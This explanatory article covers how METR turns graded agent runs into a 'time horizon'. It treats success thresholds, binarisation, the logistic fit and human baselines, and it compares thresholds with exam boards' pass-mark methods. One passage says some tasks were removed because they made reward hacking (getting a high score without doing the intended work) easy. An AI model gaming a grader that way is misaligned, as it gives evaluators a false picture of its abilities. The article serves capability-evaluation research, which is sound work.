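# Scoring AI agents against a human performance threshold, and how the threshold changes measured capability

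## How a graded score becomes a success, and a set of successes becomes a capability estimate

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through a task over many steps. Evaluators measure agents' capabilities by running them on a fixed set of tasks and grading the results, usually with a program. Some programs only mark a result right or wrong, while others return a number, such as the speed of the agent's code, the share of problems it solved, or the loss (a measure of prediction error) of a model it trained. For tasks with numeric scores, evaluators must choose a threshold that counts as success, and they often choose a level that people reached on the same task.

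METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, builds its best-known measure this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) calls the chart of these horizons against model release dates the most famous chart in AI. Each point on the chart depends on many decisions about which runs succeeded.

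### From one run to a pass rate

In one of METR's tasks, the agent receives a slow Python tool for backtesting trade executions. It has to write custom CUDA kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor), keep all the tool's functions intact, and aim for a 30-fold speed-up. METR estimates that this would take a person eight hours. The result is a matter of degree, since an agent may submit code that runs 4, 29 or 60 times faster. In a three-second task from the same collection, the agent answers "Which file is a shell script?" by choosing from four file names, so its answer is either right or wrong.

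The raw score is the number a task's grader returns. The success threshold is the raw score a run must reach to count as a success on that task, and binarisation converts the raw score to 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The shell-script question doesn't need this step. For the backtesting task, suppose an agent makes eight attempts and reaches speed-ups of 4, 11, 18, 27, 29, 31, 33 and 60 times (invented numbers). With a threshold of 30 times, three runs succeed, so the pass rate, the share of runs that count as successes, is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. The runs at 4 and 29 times are both recorded as 0. With a threshold of 25 times, the pass rate would be 62.5%.

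Eight attempts is a realistic number. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now launches six runs.

METR measures human performance with baseline runs, which are timed attempts by people called baseliners, hired mostly for their experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These runs help to set the success threshold, which is either a target score that baseliners had to reach or the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. They also determine the length of most tasks, which is usually the geometric mean of the successful runs' times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). For example, two hypothetical successful runs of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half.

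### The three task suites

METR draws its tasks from three collections. Their sizes changed in January 2026, when it replaced the original task set with Time Horizon 1.1.

| Suite | What the tasks are | Human time per task in the 2025 paper | Tasks, 2025 paper | Tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
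| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research engineering | 8 hours each | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| Total | | | 170 | 228 |

The shortest HCAST tasks take about one minute, which is too long for the oldest models. GPT-3 scored zero on every task in HCAST and RE-Bench, so Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA, a set of very short tasks on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could succeed at least sometimes. Every SWAA task is pass or fail. HCAST graders return a score between 0 and 1. Many return only 0 or 1, and for the rest METR sets a success threshold by hand. Every RE-Bench task has a graded result, but the units differ from task to task. In one task, the agent writes the fastest GPU kernel it can, and the result is the logarithm of the kernel's running time. In another, the agent repairs a corrupted language model, and the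 result is log(loss − 1.5) for the repaired model. In a third, the result is the percentage of 175 competition programming problems that the agent's system solves.

Success thresholds matter most for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that longer tasks tend to be scored continuously, and long tasks are also the ones that separate recent models from each other.

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. The tasks it modified or removed generally had a confusing description or a faulty scoring function, or made reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended work) easy. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

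### The time-horizon formula

The pass rates and task lengths go into one equation, which Kwa and colleagues fit separately for each agent:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task, and *t* is the task's length. The fit estimates two values for the agent, its 50% time horizon *h* (in the same units as *t*) and a slope β. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at *x* = 0 and approaches 1 for large positive *x* and 0 for large negative *x*.

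When a task is exactly as long as the agent's horizon, log *h* and log *t* cancel, the bracket is zero, and *p* is 0.5 whatever the slope, which is why *h* is called the "50% time horizon". With natural logarithms, the equation can be written in terms of odds as *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β, so *h* and *t* affect the odds only through their ratio.

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 (both invented) has odds of success of 60/120 on a two-hour task, or one success for every two failures, so *p* is about 33%. On a 15-minute task the odds are four to one, and *p* is 80%. With a slope of 2, *p* would drop more steeply, from 94% on the 15-minute task to 20% on the two-hour one.

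METR estimates *h* and β with logistic regression, which essentially finds the pair of values that makes the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. METR weights each task from a family of *n* similar tasks by 1/√*n*, so four variants of a crossword puzzle count as two tasks in total. On the 2025 task set, this method gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and GPT-2 a horizon of two seconds.

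The equation resembles those of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, which estimates each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead define a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They can therefore express an agent's ability in minutes or hours instead of on an abstract scale, and one agent's result does not depend on which others took the test. However, this method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

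Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula also treats *t* as exactly known, although it is often an average of a few human runs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines this simplification.

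METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so an agent may always succeed on some and always fail on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original task set. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

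### Success threshold and reliability level

The formula uses a second cut-off, the reliability level, which is easy to confuse with the success threshold. The success threshold is a score on one task, in that task's own units, such as a 30-fold speed-up. The reliability level is a probability, usually 50% or 80%, which the evaluator uses only at the end, to find the task length at which the fitted curve gives the agent that probability of success.

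The invented agent above has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Both come from the same curve and the same set of runs, with each run graded the same way for both. Raising the success threshold on the backtesting task from 30 times to 40 times, by contrast, requires regrading the runs, which changes the pass rate, and fitting a new curve, which may move both horizons. Every success behind the 80% horizon had to meet the full success threshold, so the figure does not mean that the agent's work was 80% as good as a person's.

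In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. This implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1 (own calculation, with natural logarithms), so the invented slope of 1 is at the steep end of the realistic range. Despite this difference in length, the horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 days at 50% reliability and every 204 days at 80%.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. By the formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has a 99% horizon of 60/99 of a minute, or about 36 seconds (own calculation).

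### Why evaluators binarise

Binarisation discards information, as the runs at 4 and 29 times showed. One practical reason to use it anyway is that turning each result into a 1 or a 0 puts tasks with unrelated units on the same scale. The logarithm of a running time, where lower is better, can't be meaningfully averaged with a win rate against another chatbot. An evaluator could instead rescale every raw score to run from 0 to 1, but would then have to decide what result earns a 1 on each task, and the human level is an obvious candidate there too.

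A success is also easier to interpret than a fractional score. An agent that gets halfway to the human level on every run averages 0.5 without ever matching human performance. Kwa and colleagues point out that under continuous scoring, which uses the graded score itself instead of success or failure, averaging 0.5 is easier on most tasks than matching human performance half the time.

Binary results also suit logistic regression, which models events that either happen or do not. If *p* is the predicted probability of success, each success contributes *p* to the likelihood and each failure contributes 1 − *p*. The software can also treat a score of 0.6 as six-tenths of a success, and Kwa and colleagues ran such a version as a check. But the fitted *p* is then an expected score, and the "50% horizon" becomes the task length at which the agent scores 0.5 on average.

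The case for binarising scores is weaker when all the results are in one unit, and METR no longer does it in a newer measure, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which an AI and a human would buy the same amount of improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 of human work. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5 made no real progress, so a 2% success threshold would have scored all three as failures.

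### The ceiling of the current tasks

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators need both tasks that the agent completes and a fair number that it fails. They are beginning to run out of tasks that the strongest models fail. Lee reports that METR estimated this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Long tasks should narrow that interval, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the others.

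When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Choices of analysis also affect results more in this range. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the regularisation, a term in the fit that penalises extreme parameter values, cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

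METR later extended its tasks in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. These figures are second-hand, and a 40-hour week would be two and a half times the limit in METR's May notice. The models did worse on open-ended work. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful.

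## Choosing the level of human performance that counts as success

METR sets success thresholds in two ways, depending on how it ran the human baselines. On HCAST, it gave people a score to reach and measured how long they took, so success means that the agent met the task's specification. On RE-Bench, it gave people eight hours and measured how high they scored, so success means that the agent did at least as well as experts do on average in that time.

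### The target-score rule on HCAST

For HCAST tasks with graded scores, METR sets a success threshold by hand and gives it to human baseliners as their target score. The baseliners work in the same computing environment as the agents, and they earn bonuses for reaching the target and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR uses the times of the human runs that reach the threshold to determine the task's length, and it counts agent runs that reach the same threshold as successes.

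People and agents have to reach the same score, so the task length is the time a person needs to do the work the agent completed. To use invented numbers, if people took three hours to reach 0.8 but METR passed agents at 0.5, an agent could get credit for a three-hour task by doing work that takes a person one hour.

METR still chooses the target. In the backtesting task, an evaluator could have asked for a 20-fold or 40-fold speed-up instead of 30-fold. Kwa and colleagues had at least one person complete each task, which rules out impossible targets but leaves a wide range of possible ones.

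Baselines of this kind are also a poor measure of how well people can do. Someone who reaches a 30-fold speed-up after five hours earns a bonus for finishing quickly and has no reason to continue to 60-fold. METR therefore can't work out the average or the best human score from its HCAST runs. To use either score as a threshold, it would have to hire people again and give them different instructions.

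### The mean-score rule on RE-Bench

RE-Bench tasks have no obvious finishing point, because someone can usually make a GPU kernel a little faster or a model's loss a little lower. For these fixed-time baselines, METR drew on the same pool of people as for HCAST, but limited them to eight hours and told them to score as high as they could.

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold for a task by averaging the scores of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. An agent run succeeds if it scores at least this average. The task's length is eight hours regardless of the scores.

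Under this rule, at least one expert must score below the mean and fail, unless they all get the same score. If the scores are spread evenly around the mean, about half of the experts fail. On HCAST, by contrast, every baseliner could in principle reach the target.

A pass rate of 100% on RE-Bench is therefore well above the human level. An agent whose scores were distributed like the experts' would pass about half the time, or less if a few very high scores pulled the mean up. Kwa and colleagues reported RE-Bench pass rates of 40% for o3, 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. o3's result may have been quite close to the experts' own pass rate, so it should not be read as 40% of the way to human performance.

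Newer models have gone well past that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which tabulates METR's published run logs, gives pass rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. At face value, the second figure means that nearly every run by Opus 4.6 matched what an average expert achieves in a day. The mean-score threshold can't show how far above that level the model is, or whether a later model is better.

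The eight-hour label is also only approximate for this threshold. If fewer than half of the experts reach the mean in eight hours, a typical expert would need longer, so the task is harder than its label suggests.

### Comparing five reference levels

The mean is one of several levels an evaluator could take from a set of human scores. Suppose eight experts each spend a day on an open-ended task, where higher scores are better. They score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1. An agent attempts the same task eight times and scores 0.40, 0.55, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.90. These scores are invented, as is the specification of 0.50 in the table.

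| Reference level | Threshold | Experts who pass | Agent runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | 0.50 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Median expert | 0.65 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Mean of the experts | 0.80 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 75th percentile of the experts | about 1.0 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Best expert | 2.10 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The agent passes 75% of runs when the threshold is the median human score and 12.5% when it is the mean, although both could be described as "typical human performance". The whole difference comes from one expert who scored 2.1. Without that score, the mean would drop to 0.61 and the agent would pass 6 of 8 runs (75%).

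The agent's scores make the effect larger because five of its eight runs are between 0.66 and 0.78, just above the experts' median and just below their mean. The experts' scores vary much more than the agent's, so no single threshold can show both that the agent is better than the typical expert and that it never comes near the best one.

**A fixed specification** works best when someone outside the evaluation already has a reason to set the threshold at a certain point. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment on real issues from one of METR's code repositories, in which the repository's maintainers graded the solutions. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. A threshold of 0.75 would correspond to the maintainers' everyday decision about whether to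 merge a solution.

A specification also stays the same when the evaluator hires different people or more of them. But many open-ended tasks have no such natural cutoff. For example, no particular loss marks the point where a language model is "repaired", so the evaluator has to choose a number and justify it.

**The mean** uses every expert's score and is easy to explain. When scores are normally distributed, it is also more precise than the median, which has a standard error about 25% larger. But scores on open-ended tasks may well be skewed, in which case the mean depends heavily on a few people's scores.

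The mean also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose three experts write kernels that take 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds (invented numbers). Their mean running time is 37 milliseconds, so a kernel that takes 20 would pass. But RE-Bench scores this task by the logarithm of the running time. Averaging the three logarithms and converting back gives 10 milliseconds, so the same kernel would fail. The median is 10 milliseconds on both scales.

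**The median** is easy to understand as the score that half of the experts meet or exceed. It is also less sensitive than the mean to who takes part. If any one of the eight experts had dropped out, the agent would pass 5 or 6 runs at the median, but 1, 3 or 6 at the mean, depending on who left. However, the median doesn't reflect how good the best experts are. It would still be 0.65 if the top score were 20 instead of 2.1.

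**An upper percentile** suits claims about strong experts, such as the claim that an agent could do the work of a company's better researchers. Some other evaluations use such a bar, for example the score that would have earned a medal in a competition. Estimating an upper percentile takes many human runs. With eight experts, common formulas give values from 0.98 to 1.13 for the 75th percentile and from 1.47 to 2.1 for the 90th.

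**The best human run** is the right comparison for claiming that an agent has outdone everyone who tried. It is the least stable of the five levels because it tends to rise with the number of people an evaluator hires. If the evaluator had hired a random four of these eight experts, the best score would be 2.1 half the time and 1.2 or lower otherwise. A single run can also set the threshold for every agent, even if the person got lucky or exploited a flaw in the grader.

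### Which people, and with which tools

All of these levels except the fixed specification also depend on who the experts are. METR's baseliners average about five years of relevant experience, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think these baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. "Average human performance" on RE-Bench is therefore the average of a selected group, and a sample of ordinary engineers would probably set a lower threshold.

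The threshold also depends on how well the human participants know the project, because people who already know it can do far better than equally able outsiders. In the repository experiment, a maintainer fixed one issue in 20 minutes and got full marks, while an outside baseliner spent 113 minutes on it and scored 0.25. If METR had given both groups a fixed amount of time and averaged the scores, the maintainers' threshold would have been much higher than the outsiders'. METR designs its main tasks to need little background knowledge, which reduces this gap.

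Baseliners also differ, and METR tries to match them with tasks that suit them, but Kwa and colleagues say the matching is unlikely to be perfect. A poor match lowers the mean score on RE-Bench. On HCAST, the threshold stays the same, but the baseliner takes longer or fails the task.

METR also had different rules about AI tools for the two suites. It excluded HCAST runs in which people used disallowed AI tools, but RE-Bench baseliners had access to such tools. Kwa and colleagues say this may bias the human scores on RE-Bench upwards. If so, the thresholds are higher and the agents' pass rates are lower than they would be if the baseliners had worked without AI tools.

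A small bias can change the result. Suppose AI tools had raised every expert's score in the eight-expert example by 10%. Without the tools, the median would have been about 0.59, and the agent would still pass 6 of 8 runs. But if the experts had worked unaided and tools then raised their scores by 10%, the median would rise to 0.715 and the agent would pass only 4 runs.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. The tools distort the human scores if the comparison is between an AI and a person working alone, but they belong in the baseline if it is between an AI working alone and a professional who works as professionals now do. A threshold set with the tools would go out of date, however, because people with newer tools would probably score higher. If the evaluator kept updating it, agents' pass rates would fall even if the agents had not changed.

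### What exam setters have learned about pass marks

Schools and licensing boards have dealt with the same problem for much longer, since they also have to turn test scores into passes and failures. In the teaching module *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek (1996) recounts that early specialists often treated the pass mark as an unknown quantity that a good enough study would find. In 1978, Gene Glass objected that pass marks were either plainly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. Others replied that a pass mark can depend on judgement without being capricious.

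Many specialists have since stopped looking for a correct cut score. Cizek defines standard setting as properly following a rational set of rules that leads to a number, and compares it to due process in law. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that no purely objective method exists, and that even perfectly trained judges with a perfect method would not find a "true" cut score, because there isn't one.

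Human baselines don't determine which threshold to use. Even with the eight experts' measured scores, an evaluator still has to choose between 0.65, 0.80 and 2.10.

Exam boards also distinguish between absolute standards, based on what a candidate should be able to do, and relative standards, based on how a group performed. HCAST's target scores are absolute, and RE-Bench's means are relative. But Zieky and Perie argue that all cut scores, even absolute ones, ultimately depend on norms, since nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes, which no human can do. METR's check that a person can complete each HCAST task similarly guards against setting a standard nobody can meet.

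#### How methods discipline the judgement

Cizek describes the Angoff method as the most widely used of the methods based on individual test questions. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. A judge's pass mark is the sum of these probabilities, and the panel's pass mark is the average of the judges' pass marks.

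In Cizek's example, 13 judges rate 10 questions. In the first round, the most lenient judge's pass mark is 57% and the strictest judge's is 82%. In a second round, the range narrows but still runs from 63% to 79%, and the panel's average barely changes, from 72.6% to 73.8%. Cizek warns that judges may move closer together simply because one of them dominates the discussion.

Another method would suit some AI tasks better because it starts from finished work. Judges mark each answer in a sample of real answers as a pass or a fail. A logistic regression then finds the raw score at which an answer has a 50% chance of passing. In one RE-Bench task, for example, the agent has to turn GPT-2 into an effective chatbot, and the raw score is the chatbot's win rate against two other models. Judges could read conversations with chatbots of varying quality and mark each chatbot as effective or not. The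 threshold would be the win rate at which a chatbot has a 50% chance of being judged effective.

Hofstee's method combines absolute and relative standards. Judges choose a range of acceptable thresholds and a range of acceptable failure rates. Suppose the judges want a threshold between 0.50 and 1.00 for the task in the eight-expert example, and think that between 20% and 60% of experts should fail (invented numbers). The evaluator draws a straight line from the strictest threshold and lowest failure rate (1.00 and 20%) to the most lenient threshold and highest failure rate (0.50 and 60%). The final threshold is the point on this line where the failure rate matches the share of experts who actually fail at that threshold.

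Here the line meets the experts' real failure rates at a threshold of 0.625. The line gives a failure rate of 50% at that threshold, and four of the eight experts do score below 0.625. The agent would pass 6 of its 8 runs. If the line never meets the real failure rates, the method gives no answer, and the judges' demands are inconsistent with the data.

#### The average and the borderline

Exam setters usually look for the borderline between passing and failing, and Zieky and Perie warn that focusing on the average member of a group doesn't help find it. The average qualified doctor, for example, knows much more than the minimum a doctor needs. A licensing exam that used the average as its pass mark would fail about half the profession.

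This is a strong objection to the mean-score rule if a pass is meant to show that an agent is competent. In the eight-expert example, five of the experts would count as incompetent by that standard, although the evaluator hired them for their expertise. An evaluator interested in competence would need a lower threshold. Cizek mentions one relative rule that sets the pass mark one standard deviation below the group's mean. In the example, this is about 0.17, which seven of the experts and all eight agent runs reach.

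Setting the threshold at the low end of the experts' scores may be too lenient, since those scores could come from people who were badly matched to the task or got stuck early. The mean is also easier to defend if the claim is only that the agent did as well as the average expert. Cizek cites Michael Kane's distinction between the "performance standard", which is the level of performance in words, such as "as good as a competent engineer", and the "passing score", which is the number that represents it. A threshold of 0.80 may represent "as good as the average of these experts" well but "competent" badly.

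#### The cost of each kind of mistake

Raising the threshold reduces the number of agents that pass when they should fail, but increases the number that fail when they should pass. Zieky and Perie give the example of a test for airline pilots, where passing someone who should fail is clearly worse than failing someone who should pass. They say that in most academic settings it is much harder to tell which mistake does more harm, and that the answer is a matter of values.

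AI evaluations have the same problem, and which mistake is worse depends on how people use the results. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safety measures a model needs. For that purpose, a threshold that is too high is more dangerous, because a capable model would look weak and might go without safeguards. For a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, a threshold that is too low is worse, because the company may rely on poor work.

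One threshold may not suit every use of a test. Zieky and Perie give the example of a university that tests the English of applicants to its graduate programmes, where the English department may need a higher pass mark than the mathematics department. With fixed-time baselines, an AI evaluator can easily set a different threshold for each use, because the human scores already exist and only the grading has to change. With target-score baselines, people stopped when they reached the target, so a higher threshold would need new human runs.

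## Selecting human runs and assigning a length to the task

On HCAST, the target score determines both which agent runs succeed and which human runs count towards the task's length. Changing the target score can therefore affect both the pass rates and the task lengths used in the time-horizon formula.

METR leaves out the runs of people who miss the target, so those runs don't affect the task's length. Nearly half of the human runs on the longer tasks may have dropped out for this or other reasons, so the rule has a large effect on what "a four-hour task" means.

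### From recorded attempts to a task length

METR records baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used the attempts METR had already collected for HCAST on the tasks they were using. They dropped runs with problems, such as the use of disallowed AI tools, and then runs that failed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its remaining runs. Where no run remained, they estimated the length by hand.

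Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean because people's times on a task are roughly log-normally distributed, so a person is about as likely to take more than twice the typical time as less than half of it. A single very slow person raises an ordinary average much more than a geometric mean. They also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' results better. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR says that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. If the times are log-normal, this implies that a typical baseliner's time differs from the group's median by a factor of about two (own calculation).

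The paper gives two different totals for the human runs. The main text lists 558 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of them successful, while the appendix reports 286 successful HCAST runs out of about 460 attempts. The roughly 100 extra runs in the first total are probably from RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach and so could not succeed in the same sense. METR kept 51% of the runs by the first count and 62% by the second (own calculation). Neither figure is exactly a success rate, because some of the excluded runs broke the rules.

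On SWAA, the suite of tasks that take a few seconds, 236 of 249 human runs succeeded. Few failures were left to drop because METR had already removed any SWAA task that more than one person failed. METR employees did these runs in a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement.

### Tasks without a usable human time

In the 2025 paper, 148 of 169 tasks had human baselines (the paper elsewhere counts 170 tasks). METR estimated the lengths of the other 21, all from HCAST. Someone had completed each of these at least once, but many of those check runs were by METR's own staff or under looser conditions, so METR did not count them as baselines. It based its estimates partly on these runs and partly on the measured lengths of similar tasks.

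METR relied more on expert estimates of task length as its suite grew. In 2025 it used them for 12% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalyzed METR's data, report that it used them for 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, or about 66, even though people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR used an estimate when it had no successful human run or too few to trust.

Long tasks are the most likely to have estimated rather than measured lengths. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, down from 6 of 14 in the original suite. METR also changed its human time estimates for 26 existing tasks in the same update.

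*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes a task the contributor wrote that no baseliner ever completed. METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a playtester, whom the contributor had recruited and managed. Both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the playtester but objects to the incentive. METR's data also list 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard version, which can't both be right.

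These estimates made little difference to the trend in 2025. When abstractapplic reproduced METR's analysis using only tasks with human baselines, the trend still pointed to AIs completing month-long tasks before 2030. One possible reason is that METR corrected well for bias in its estimates. Another is that most of the estimated tasks were too hard for any agent, so it hardly mattered whether a task was labeled 10 hours or 18. As abstractapplic warned at the time, the second reason no longer holds once agents start completing these tasks.

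METR has the same concern. It wrote in a January 2026 note that random errors in the baselines had little effect on the results, but that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR's estimates for long tasks are all too high or all too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, replied to abstractapplic that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and that he wished it had baselines for every task.

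### Why METR leaves out failed runs

Kwa and colleagues give a practical reason and a principled one. The practical reason is the cost of collecting enough human attempts to use failures properly. METR would have to estimate how people's chance of success on each task rises with the time they spend, which takes many more than four attempts.

The principled reason is that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. If someone leaves a task after 40 minutes to pick up a child from school, the 40 minutes are almost no evidence of how hard the task is.

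Other failures do contain information. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a co-author of the paper, said that when a person with reasonable expertise fails, this is evidence that the task is harder. He suggested survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research for studies that end before every patient has had the event of interest. The analysis would treat a person who stops after six hours without success as needing more than six hours.

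In a made-up example, two people finish a task in two and four hours, and two others are still stuck when they stop at six hours. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of only the first two times, which gives a task length of 2.8 hours. If the other two would have finished eventually, each would have taken more than six hours, so the geometric mean of all four times would be more than 4.1 hours. METR agrees that survival analysis would make its task lengths longer.

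Standard survival analysis methods assume that people who stop at six hours would have needed about as much extra time as people who are still working at that point. This assumption fails if baseliners tend to quit when they see that they are far from a solution, or if some could never finish because they don't know the field.

### The bias towards short lengths

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful human runs makes task lengths too short and leads them to underestimate the agents. An agent that completes a task labelled three hours gets credit for three hours of human work, even if a typical baseliner would have needed six.

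The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the lengths of these tasks and expect they may be underestimates. If so, the measured trend may also be too slow, because the newest models complete the longest tasks.

A cut-off makes this worse. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task, and abstractapplic illustrates the effect with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If people have to stop at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours. Both tasks therefore get a length of about 4 hours, though the geometric mean without the cut-off would be 4.8 hours for the first task and 38.5 hours for the second (own calculation).

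These two tasks would have very different success rates, 78% and 7%. With four attempts, the second task has only about a one in four chance of any success. If nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate the length, and the estimate may be much closer to the truth. So the same task could enter the suite as a 4-hour or a 40-hour task, depending on whether one person got lucky.

Filan raised a related objection that doesn't depend on a cut-off. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long. The equation is harder in the sense that far fewer people can solve it, but the times of those who succeed don't reflect this. Counting only successes could therefore compress the range of measured difficulty.

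Rein replied that METR wants to take expertise out of the measure because many benchmarks already test whether AIs can answer questions that few people can. AIs that do well on those benchmarks still fail at long, fairly ordinary work. He speculated that the time taken by people with the right background may better reflect the number of actions a task requires. This reasoning justifies ignoring the failures of people who lack the background, but not the failures of people who have it and run out of time.

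### The human time horizon

METR can also fit the curve it uses for agents to its human baseliners' successes and failures. This gave a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight hours, because they paid people to work for up to eight hours and a typical person should finish an eight-hour task within that limit about half the time.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that reanalyses METR's data, puts the human horizon at 50% reliability at 98 minutes and GPT-5's at 137 minutes on the original task set. Taken at face value, this would mean that AIs have already overtaken METR's baseliners at that reliability. But the human success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so people still did better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. On the human curve, people succeed at about 30% of eight-hour tasks (own calculation)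 and 22% of 16-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues think the human horizon is artificially low because of how METR paid people. METR wanted as many successful runs as possible, so it rewarded success. A baseliner who doubted they would finish could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to a more promising task. When METR staff reviewed the recordings, they saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

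The pay scheme, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph* from METR's description of HCAST, supports this explanation. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. For a hypothetical baseliner on $80 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, the bonuses would be $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest. Someone who is stuck after an hour has earned $80 and has little chance of either bonus, so it makes sense to leave for another task.

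Whether METR is right to ignore failed runs depends on why people failed, and so does the interpretation of the human horizon. If most of them left because of the pay, METR's filter is justified and the human horizon of 1.5 hours is too low. If most of them found the tasks too hard, 1.5 hours is a fair estimate of what these people can do, and METR's task lengths are too short. Both probably happened, and a recording of someone giving up doesn't always show the reason.

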